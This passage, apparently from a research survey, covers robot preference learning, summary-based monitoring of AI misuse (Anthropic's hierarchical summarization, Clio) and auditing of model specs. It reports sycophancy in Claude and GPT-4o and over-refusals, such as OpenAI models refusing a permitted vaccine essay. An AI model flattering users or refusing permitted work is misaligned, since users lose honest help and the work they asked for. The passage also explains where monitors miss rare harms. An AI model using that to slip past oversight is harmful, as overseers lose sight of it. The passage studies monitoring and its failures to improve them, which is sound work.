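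In the coffee example, ASQ would flag the laptop. It would flag the notebook only if someone had listed it as a candidate and GPT-5.2 had kept it. That is unlikely, because the model is prompted to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. To account for the neighbor's sleep, ASQ would need a feature for noise. In the toddler case, the statistics are misleading. The cup always ends up 4 to 6 centimeters from the edge, as if people were placing it there carefully, so the robot may mistake a bad habit that everyone in the household shares for a preference.

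Even a well-aimed question fails if the person has never formed a view on the subject. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they were pretending to buy. Participants could answer directly or first ask for examples or an explanation, and every participant needed help with at least one feature. Examples then led to a stated preference in 85% of cases and explanations in 75%. Any written preference counted as a success, so the study does not show that people would keep to it later. But the results suggest that a picture of the toddler's small hand reaching for the cup would probably work better than a question about "distance from the edge".

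### Turning a complaint into an edit

Often the owner has already noticed the problem and can just say so. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses GPT-4o to turn a complaint such as "Don't spill on my laptop" into edits to the list of features:

1. ADD: The model judges whether the known features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code for it.
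2. GENERALIZE: The model infers the reason for the complaint and broadens any feature that the reason applies to, for example from laptops to all electronic devices. This step draws on *GIFT* (2026), which infers people's intentions from demonstrations.
3. MASK: The model goes through the features one by one and removes those the task does not need.

Demonstrations then set the weights, as in ALGAE.

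On seven grid-world problems that needed different combinations of edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. ALGAE matched it when a missing feature was the only flaw, but scored 0.69 when all three edits were needed. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic scores, with 0.64 on the simplest problem and 0.99 on a harder one.

In separate tests of each operation, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about 17% of complaints would lead to at least one wrong edit, which is a good reason to show the owner the new list.

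Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm, and they rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding their intent. But the experimenters had already chosen the preference, and participants could replay the ideal trajectory as often as they liked, so they could describe a visible difference, which is much easier than noticing that something is missing. In the ASQ study, participants who saw only the robot's own attempt often misidentified the neglected feature.

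A robot can also behave well when its objective leaves out something the user cares about. In one of the paper's coffee examples, a phone lies next to the laptop. The robot has a feature for the laptop but none for the phone. Steering around the laptop also takes it around the phone, so the user is satisfied. The user can see the omission only when the laptop is gone and the robot carries coffee over the phone. Until then, a user who corrects only the mistakes they see has no reason to mention the phone.

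For the coffee robot, one complaint about the laptop could protect the phone as well. A complaint about the notebook would add it to the list but would be harder to generalize, because GENERALIZE can use only the properties recorded for each object. If the notebook is recorded as "paper", the robot may start avoiding napkins and newspapers, and probably nobody has recorded it as "irreplaceable". The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The objective would probably include the toddler only after an accident, and it might never include the neighbor, who isn't there to complain.

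### Choosing a method

| Neglected attribute | Feature traces | ALGAE | ASQ | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spills on the laptop | Found after a push | Found | Found if on the list | Found after a complaint |
| Keepsake notebook | Found after a push | Probably misread | Missed unless on the list | Found, perhaps too broadly |
| Toddler's reach | Missed | Missed | Mistaken for a preference | Missed until someone complains |
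| Neighbor's sleep | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed unless the neighbor can complain |

The choice of method depends mostly on who already has the information. If someone is complaining, FLEX is the obvious place to start, because a sentence takes less effort than a demonstration. Feature traces suit an attribute that the owner can show but not describe. ASQ makes sense when there are plenty of demonstrations and a good list of candidate features. Without such a list, ALGAE can propose features itself, provided most people would recognize the missing attribute.

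These methods don't help much with the toddler or the neighbor, because they all learn from what the household does or says. A language model can help if someone asks it directly who might be harmed, without presenting the demonstrations as correct. A similar simple prompt did badly in the ALGAE experiments because the irrelevant features it produced went straight into the objective. Such features would do much less harm in a list of questions for a person to answer.

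The neighbor also needs a way to complain. People who have quit a content feed are in a similar position, because their dissatisfaction no longer appears in the engagement data.

### What a false flag costs

A longer list of questions will contain more false flags, meaning attributes that don't matter or that the objective already handles well. If a flag does nothing except prompt a question, it is worth raising when

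chance that the flag is real × harm it would prevent > cost of asking

If answering takes the owner a minute, worth 50 cents, and a spill would ruin a $1,000 laptop, the question is worth asking even if it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a spill. But an owner asked twenty such questions every morning would soon lose patience and answer carelessly.

A false flag does more harm if it changes the objective before anyone has answered. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced ASQ's extra demonstrations with a simpler task in which the person chooses the better of two trajectories. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, but for a flagged feature it discards the evidence from the demonstrations and starts again from zero.

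This helps when the flag is right. In simulation, normalized reward after five questions was 13.0% higher than with a standard method that kept the misleading evidence. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in an earlier group that guided an arm by hand, although overall workload was not significantly lower. A wrong flag makes the robot lose something it had learned correctly, and it does worse until new answers replace what it lost. After a false flag on height, the coffee robot might carry the cup too high until the owner has answered several questions.

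A false feature can also be in an objective for a while before it does harm. In the FLEX coffee example, the user at first sees only a bowl on the table and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. Later, the bowl is next to the laptop, and the robot, following the instruction, moves the coffee toward the laptop. The user notices and tells the robot to ignore the bowl. Systems that add criteria during training without asking anyone have no user to catch such a mistake.

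Merker and colleagues suggest that future versions of ASQ have the robot name the uncertain feature and ask whether it matters before collecting demonstrations. The owner would have to answer an extra question for each feature the objective really leaves out, but a false alarm would take only one answer and leave the objective unchanged.

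## Summarising harms for the people who oversee a system

The owner of a coffee robot can watch it in person, but the overseers of a chatbot with millions of users can read only a tiny fraction of its output. They need a summary of the full record before they can act on it. A language model can write one with little human effort, but the summary is itself an incomplete proxy for the record.

### Hierarchical summarization

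In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The company had safeguards against the misuse it expected, such as spam and fraud, but it also wanted to find misuse it had not thought of. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the method it built:

1. A model summarizes each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The summary has a few hundred and covers what the user wanted, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used.
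2. A model reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down the user's activity, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns the activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its prompt. The tier determines whether a person reviews the case.
4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding what to do.

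Usage summaries are necessary because some harms appear only across multiple interactions. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can tell the difference only by seeing the requests together. Conventional monitoring relies on classifiers that score each interaction for particular harms, and adding up a user's scores doesn't help if every score is close to zero.

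The prompt includes a list of known harms and an instruction to flag anything overtly harmful that is not on it. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. This is evidence that a summarizer can go beyond its list, but it is an easy case because almost anyone would find such a purchase alarming. Neglected attributes are often less obvious; for example, trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

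Anthropic's staff compared interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor flaws. Usage summaries are harder to check because they draw broader conclusions. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice but give no such figures for them. Reviewers open the original records only after a usage summary has raised suspicion, so they miss any harmful activity that a summary makes look innocent. They also see the model's verdict before the evidence, which can influence their judgment.

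### How well summaries help a monitor

An outside test found that hierarchical summarization had a limited benefit. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 harmful computer tasks, and used language models to monitor the agents that attempted them. The monitors caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. Hierarchical summarization improved this by up to 13%, with a larger gain for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Tian and colleagues still consider monitoring unreliable. Their success rate counts only harmful tasks, so it does not measure how many harmless ones the monitors would flag. Each task was also a single episode, so the benchmark did not test harms like click farms, where usage summaries should help most.

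Part of the gain may come from giving the monitor less to read. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 miss dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity come first. Periodically reminding the models what to look for partly restores their performance. With hierarchical summarization, the model that writes the usage summary doesn't have to read such long records, but another model still has to read each one to write the interaction summary. Anything that model overlooks will be missing from every later step.

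### Looking across users with Clio

A usage summary that covers one user can easily miss a harm that each user encounters only once. Anthropic's Clio is a tool for finding patterns across many users (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or task. Clio then groups conversations that are similar on a chosen facet, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of these groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

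Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, however consequential, and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. The choice of facet also limits what it can find. If Clio groups conversations by task, flattery about poems and flattery about business plans will land in different clusters, and no cluster will be about flattery unless someone thinks to ask about it.

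Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and staff examined clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This is a quick way to correct a monitor, but it treats Claude's ratings as the truth. If Claude and the classifiers both miss a harm, there is no disagreement for staff to examine.

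### Changes that followed

At least one written policy has changed after investigations that used these tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes cases such as a novice developing malware, and says that Clio and hierarchical summarization, along with classifiers, helped staff find and investigate them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) cites that report for the risks that led to a new section on attacks against computers and networks. It also lists user feedback, product changes and regulation as reasons for the overall update, so the summaries were at most part of the cause.

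The new section took effect on September 15, 2025, 145 days after the threat report came out. Anthropic had already banned the accounts by then, so the delay did not let those users continue. The Usage Policy governs what people may do with Claude, not what Anthropic trains Claude to do.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a clearer example of a change to training. The company ran a privacy-preserving analysis tool on 1 million conversations and identified about 38,000 in which people wanted personal guidance. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of conversations about relationships. Users challenged Claude more often in that area, and across all the guidance conversations the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users did this and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained new models on artificial relationship scenarios based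 on the ways users push back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the models. Still, the analysis gave its staff something specific to train on, which is the purpose of the understanding step in the revision loop. Anthropic was already measuring sycophancy, so the analysis showed where it was happening rather than uncovering a neglected attribute. Conversations about spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy (38%) than those about relationships, but Anthropic focused on relationships because they accounted for the most cases. That priority is reasonable, but ranking harms by volume tends to leave rare ones for later.

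### What summaries leave out

Omissions from a summary are hard to spot because they leave nothing to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, *COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026). A summary can omit an essential condition even when every sentence in it is true.

Some of the best measurements of omissions in AI summaries come from medicine. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, or invented statements. In their own study, two physicians examined possible omissions from 25 summaries of hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The summaries had an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions each that at least one physician confirmed. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 98%, because Anthropic's staff were asking whether a summary was complete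 enough to judge harm. A summary can pass that test for the harms its readers have in mind and still omit the first sign of another harm.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tracked which information 13 models kept as their summaries shrank from 200 words to 10. Each model was very consistent in what it kept, and models from different companies kept broadly similar information. But their choices correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of importance, at 0.24 on average. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the experts often disagreed with one another, and models newer than the GPT-4o generation may do better.

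Asking a model what it considers important is not a reliable check either. For reports of clinical trials, three physicians gave statistically significant results the top rating of 5. The models rated these results 4 when asked, but the content of their summaries implied a rating of only 2.5. A second summarizer from another company may not help much if it tends to drop the same details.

Summaries also tend to represent unusual views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares how well 18 models represented individual opinions when they summarized 1,000 at a time. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions that their holders considered unusual scored up to 0.08 lower than others on tariff policy and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. These gaps are small, but larger than the 0.001 to 0.002 differences between randomly chosen groups of opinions. People who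 thought their views were unusual often expressed them with uncertainty, which may have made the views easier to overlook. The first reports of a new harm are likely to be rare and tentative too. In a separate test, summaries stopped improving once they covered more than about 100 opinions, and a usage summary can cover several hundred interactions.

Summarizing a record in stages helps keep a model from omitting material because of where it appears, but doesn't correct other biases in what the model selects. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize debates from the European Parliament. When the models summarized a whole debate at once, most of them favored speakers near the beginning or the end, and two small models left out many speakers in the middle altogether. An instruction to give every speaker equal attention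 made no significant difference. Summarizing each speech first and then combining the results by theme substantially reduced this bias. However, left-of-center parties still fared better than others, and speakers of languages other than English still fared worse.

### A harm in 1 of 2,000 interactions

To illustrate how these losses add up, suppose a chatbot has 5,000 users and each has 200 interactions a week, for a total of 1 million. In 1 interaction out of 2,000, the chatbot talks someone out of getting a second medical opinion. That makes 500 cases a week. The number that reach the overseers' usage summaries is:

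cases still visible = 500 × share kept in interaction summaries × share kept in usage summaries

The rates in this example are invented. If this harm is on the summarizer's list, suppose interaction summaries keep 95% of cases and usage summaries keep 90% of those. If it isn't on the list, suppose interaction summaries keep 60% of cases and usage summaries keep only 10% of those, because most affected users have just one case among their 200 interactions. The last column supposes that all 500 cases involve five heavy users with 100 cases each, which makes the pattern too prominent for their usage summaries to omit.

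| | Listed, scattered | Unlisted, scattered | Unlisted, five users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the original records | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cases in interaction summaries | 475 | 300 | 300 |
| Cases reflected in usage summaries | 428 | 30 | 300 |

When the harm is unlisted and scattered, the summaries omit 94% of the cases. Overseers who read 100 of the 5,000 usage summaries at random would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one case. Triage could easily lower that chance, because a single line about a second opinion would rank below evidence of fraud.

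The loss also distorts comparisons between listed and unlisted harms. If the chatbot caused one of each equally often, the listed harm would appear about 14 times as common in the usage summaries. It would then look to overseers as if their list already covered nearly everything.

Grouping the interaction summaries by the kind of advice the chatbot gave, rather than by user, would bring the 300 remaining cases together, but it could not recover the 200 cases already left out of the summaries.

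### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard in this example is to have the summarizer answer, for every interaction, whether anything went badly for the user or anyone else in a way that the list does not cover. The answers go straight to the overseers, so usage summaries cannot drop them. Suppose this question raises the share of harmful cases that remain after the first summary from 60% to 80%, but also falsely flags 1% of harmless interactions. The overseers then have about 10,400 flags, of which 400 are real. A random sample of 200 would include about eight real ones, enough to suggest a pattern.

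A direct question may work, since Chang and colleagues found that models recognized household hazards much more often when asked about them. But the instruction to treat speakers equally did not improve the parliamentary summaries, so a developer should measure the question's effect before relying on it.

Links to evidence let reviewers catch false claims in a summary, but can't lead them to cases the summary left out. *TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading academic papers, attaches a source reference to each key point so that readers can check the original. The citations in Anthropic's usage summaries serve the same purpose. Such checks matter more when there are several levels of summary, because Ou and Lapata (2025) found in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. Reintroducing source passages during merging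 improved the results.

Random samples of the original records can reveal harms that the summaries leave out, because they don't depend on a model's idea of what is important. But they are an inefficient way to find rare harms. Overseers who read 500 interactions have only a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the second-opinion cases. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 6,000, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. A smaller sample is still useful for comparing records with their summaries and estimating how much the summaries omit.

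For the example, a modest version of each safeguard would take this much staff time:

| Safeguard | Work each week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standing question | 200 flags, 30 seconds each | 1.7 |
| Links to evidence | 5 links in each of 100 usage summaries, 2 minutes each | 16.7 |
| Random original records | 500 interactions, 2 minutes each | 16.7 |

This is almost a full-time job, but it need not add much to the revision delay. Checking the links adds ten minutes to each case, and other staff can review the flags and random records at the same time.

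Overseers could also check summaries for omissions automatically. Lin and colleagues' detector takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. At those prices, checking all 5,000 usage summaries would cost $150 to $650 a week, while checking the million interaction summaries would cost at least $30,000. The detector learned what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI tools became common, and it found more confirmed omissions than a system that relied on a language model's judgment of importance. But it would tend to miss anything that clinicians habitually left out, and most overseers of AI systems have no comparable archive for training a detector.

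Random sampling also reduces users' privacy, since staff have to read unflagged conversations. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic checked some of its automated ratings by hand, using only conversations that users had agreed to share through a feedback button. This protected other users' privacy, but it left out everyone who didn't use the button.

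## Drafting changes to written rules

Once overseers understand a harm, someone has to draft a change to the objective. A chatbot's objective often includes a model specification, a written rulebook such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Developers use these documents both to train models and to judge their answers, so a badly written rule can harm both training and evaluation.

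Suppose the overseers of the chatbot that talked people out of second medical opinions want to add the rule "Encourage users to get a second opinion on a serious diagnosis." The rule is quick to write, but it may clash with an existing rule against unrequested advice, and models may disagree about which diagnoses are serious. AI is already useful for finding and fixing such problems. It is much less clear whether it notices when the rules omit something people care about.

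### Looking for disagreement between models

One way to find a weak spot is to give several models the same difficult request and compare their responses. If a rule is vague or contradicts another rule, the models trained on it have received mixed signals and may settle on different answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tried this on a large scale:

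1. They drew 150,000 pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 that Claude had expressed in real conversations.
2. Models wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, along with versions in which the user clearly favors one side. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded.
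4. For each value in a scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and placed every response on it.

In one scenario, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. A model can either do exactly what the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision.

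The disagreement score is the standard deviation (SD) of the models' positions, on whichever value divides them more:

disagreement = max(SD on value 1, SD on value 2)

Five models that score 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of 1.8, above the threshold of 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues used. Most of the models diverged in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models points to defects in the rules. They had three models judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges found that all five responses definitely or possibly violated it in 1.1% of random scenarios and 5.1% of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models. Among the latter, the rate ranged from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. The paper reports that such failures are 5 to 13 times as common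 when disagreement is high. When five quite different responses all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable option.

The judges agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their disagreements were also informative. One was over a homeschool science curriculum that an OpenAI model wrote for a parent who wanted evolution and climate change left out. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that it omitted established science. People revising the Model Spec can learn from this that its rules on factual accuracy should say whether omissions count.

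Comparing models' responses can even hint at an attribute the rules neglect. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. The judges passed every response, although only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Users would care about these suggestions, but the rules did not reward them. A comparison can hint at such an attribute only if at least one model already has it.

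### Auditing the text

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models can also mislead. Models may disagree because of their training even when a rule is clear. If they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, there is no disagreement to observe.

The stress tests include a case of this second kind. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this put a principle of factual accuracy above others that allow arguments from any point of view. The judges flagged the refusals, but a search limited to scenarios where the models disagreed would have skipped them. Such a search might skip many other failures too. If all five models fail in 1.1% of 410,000 scenarios, there are about 4,500 such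 failures, but if they fail in 5.1% of the 26,295 scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, there are only about 1,340. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues had removed near-duplicates from the smaller set.

Xie and colleagues' method, VeriSpec, checks the document itself. They applied it to the August 2026 version of the Model Spec:

1. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helps mark every statement that prescribes behavior, then records when it applies and what it requires. This gave 405 rules.
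2. VeriSpec groups related rules from different parts of the document. Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so it forms 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. All the rules in a group have the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already says which level wins a conflict.
3. Claude Opus 5 searches each group for contradictions.
4. Two people review every report.

The third step uses a strict definition. If P is the condition under which a rule applies and Q is the behavior it requires, rules i and j are inconsistent when:

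some situation s satisfies both Pᵢ and Pⱼ, and no response satisfies both Qᵢ and Qⱼ

The model has to describe such a situation and explain why no exception or example elsewhere in the document settles the conflict.

In one confirmed case, a user asks the model to add comments to a piece of code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, but under another, code should run. The model can't explain the error either, because the user wants no other text. In another case, a developer needs an automated translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids comments on the output, and another requires the model to point out false premises.

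VeriSpec reported 13 inconsistencies, and the reviewers confirmed five of them. Running the models cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed inconsistency. OpenAI's Model Spec developers responded positively and began internal discussions. The count reached 13 only on the fifth and last pass, so a sixth might have found more.

Requiring proof saves reviewers a lot of time. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same groups and asked for inconsistencies without requiring proof, it reported 221, of which three were real. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 221 would take almost 37 hours, compared with just over two hours for VeriSpec's 13 reports. A single prompt containing the whole Model Spec produced 16 reports and no real inconsistencies.

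| Defect | Comparing models | VeriSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction that divides models | Likely found | Likely found if both rules have equal authority |
| Contradiction that models resolve alike | Missed unless judges flag the responses | Likely found if both rules have equal authority |
| Vague wording | Found if models read it differently | Outside its scope |
| Attribute that no rule mentions | Found only if some models respect it anyway | Missed |

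An audit at this price is clearly worthwhile for a developer with a long specification. But VeriSpec can only compare existing rules. It could warn the overseers that their second-opinion rule conflicts with another rule, but it would not have suggested the second-opinion rule itself.

### From a disagreement to a new rule

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco uses AI both to find defects in written rules and to fix them. The rules define categories of harmful conversation, such as harassment. Berlin and Swanda call each definition a constitution, although it covers one category rather than a model's general behavior. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines of required elements, exceptions and worked examples.

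One real amendment to it concerned threats that a user merely quotes. As an invented example, suppose a forum moderator pastes a threatening message into a chatbot and asks whether to ban the sender. The cycle would go like this:

1. A person points out a problem and gives a direction, such as "reporting a threat is not harassment".
2. An AI assistant edits the relevant passages and checks them against the rest of the definition and the definitions of other categories.
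3. Models from several vendors label 200 to 300 real conversations. One model finds harassing content in the moderator's conversation because it contains a threat. Another finds none because the moderator is only reporting it.
4. The assistant traces the disagreement to a passage that doesn't mention quotations. It drafts a patch: a threat quoted for reporting or moderation does not count as harassing content.
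5. A person accepts, modifies or rejects the patch.
6. The models label the same conversations again, to check that the disagreement has gone and no new one has appeared.

The cycle can also start at step 3, with a disagreement that no person had noticed. The models come from different vendors because models from the same family share biases and may produce the same bad reading.

Most of the suggested patches to the harassment rules were on target, but a minority conflicted with earlier rulings or unrelated sections, so the person in step 5 has to review them carefully. Berlin and Swanda have not systematically measured the quality of the patches, and they say some suggestions still mislead reviewers.

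The finished definitions make models more consistent with each other. Berlin and Swanda tested them on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the full definition, they disagreed in 0.4. This 57-fold reduction was the best of many results. At the other extreme, disagreement between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro about hateful content fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

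Models also agreed with one another more often than people did when both used the full definitions. On 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of test prompts about harmful behavior, the rates of split votes about the user's intent were:

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

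The gap for harassment amounts to about two conversations out of 392. For nonviolent crime it is large, and the reason for it matters.

### Consistent readings of an incomplete rule

Cisco's definition of nonviolent crime includes piracy, but three of the four annotators did not flag a HarmBench prompt about how to download a copyrighted movie for free. There were about 100 similar cases. Berlin and Swanda correctly count this as a failure to follow the written rule, but it could also be evidence that the rule doesn't match what people consider criminal. A model that follows the text faithfully produces cleaner labels, but those labels don't reveal any such mismatch.

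Disagreement among human annotators also exposed a missing rule. One annotator out of four flagged a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. The definition of hate speech did not cover genocide denial, which Berlin and Swanda call a genuine gap. Three models applying the definition strictly could have agreed that the request was not hate speech, and the cycle would then have produced no disagreement to investigate.

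The first version of the harassment definition suggests how large such gaps can be. It required an identifiable real target and excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, it missed 26 (65%) of the conversations that people had labeled as harassment. In 17 of these, someone asked for fabricated, defamatory material about a named politician. Another six had generic targets, as in a request to "bully a child". All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment.

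By version 1.5 the share of missed cases had fallen to 48%, and false alarms had become slightly rarer. That is real progress, but the definition still missed about 19 of some 40 cases. None of the patches that Berlin and Swanda describe deals with invented stories about politicians, the largest group of misses. This is to be expected when disagreement between models drives the revisions, because models will agree on a clear exclusion even when it is wrong.

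Three leading models using the full definition disagreed about harassing intent in at most 1 in 1,000 WildChat conversations. But only about 9 in 1,000 conversations in Cisco's own traffic involve suspected harassment. When harassment is that rare, models can agree almost perfectly even if the definition misses much of it, although the datasets differ and the two figures aren't directly comparable. A better test of coverage would ask people to judge conversations before they read the definition, then look at where the definition contradicts their judgments.

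Adding test cases helps only in situations someone has thought to test. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) had a model turn a policy sentence into a formal rule and checked each draft against six hidden cases. All five runs produced a rule that passed, two of them after one repair. They conclude that writing rules now takes little effort and checking them becomes the bottleneck. They also warn that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in situations no case covers. Their example policy requires a receipt for expense claims above 500 francs. If no test involves a claim of exactly 500 francs, a rule that requires a receipt for claims of 500 francs or more also passes.

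### What law suggests about ambiguous rules

Legal systems have dealt with ambiguous rules for much longer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow two of their remedies. Legislatures and agencies rewrite vague rules, and judges follow canons of interpretation, general principles for reading a law. For example, one judge may read the words narrowly, while another reads them broadly in light of the law's purpose.

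He et al. adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five models judge whether responses complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the scenarios. Telling all the models to use the same canon of interpretation generally reduced disagreement, though the most useful canon varied by rule.

For the other remedy, one model proposed new wordings and another judged them using 12 different canons. The aim was to reduce the entropy of the verdicts. If p is the share of readings under which a response complies, then:

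entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 6–6 split has an entropy of 1, an 11–1 split has 0.41 and a unanimous verdict has 0. Small changes in wording cut the average sharply for all five of the rules that He and colleagues rewrote. Three of them were:

| Original duty | Entropy | Revised duty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
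| Respect privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | Do not include content that violates it | 0.051 |

Each of these revisions turns a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. A neutral summary of the slave trade might break the original first rule, because it doesn't oppose slavery, but it would satisfy the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But readers can agree more easily on whether a response attacks privacy than on whether it respects privacy, so choosing rules by how well readers agree may favor rules that require less. Agreement is then a proxy for how good a rule is, and relying on it could lead to the neglect of active opposition to cruelty.

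He et al. acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. One of their methods penalizes long edits, which keeps the wording close to the original, but an edit of a few words can still remove a duty.

Vagueness can also be useful. Lawmakers sometimes choose a broad standard because they can't foresee every case. A rule against endangering users' health would cover the second-opinion problem even if nobody had thought of it, while a precise list of forbidden medical advice might not. The overseers would do better to keep the broad rule and add the precise list under it.

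### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process that people control throughout. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. Changes usually start with public feedback, problems that staff find in testing, new policies or new products. The writers try to spell out conflicts between rules, such as the one between being warm and being honest. Even so, one of VeriSpec's five confirmed inconsistencies involved a similar tension. When a parent describes putting their child at risk and asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom," one rule permits polite reassurance while another forbids flattery.

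Even after a rule change is approved, training may lag behind the document. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. It has released a set of tests that help show whether models interpret the rules as intended.

In 2025, OpenAI tried giving AI a larger part in drafting rule changes. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several sensitive prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. It agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

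OpenAI then tried two ways of turning those gaps into amendments. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher recognized that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. But OpenAI expects the human-led version to scale badly, because a researcher can't read the explanations of a million people.

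The automated version also depends heavily on how the AI interprets the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking had been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training and not because the text was clear. If so, the 80% figure overstates how well the written rules match public opinion, and the automated search would miss gaps that the model had filled in.

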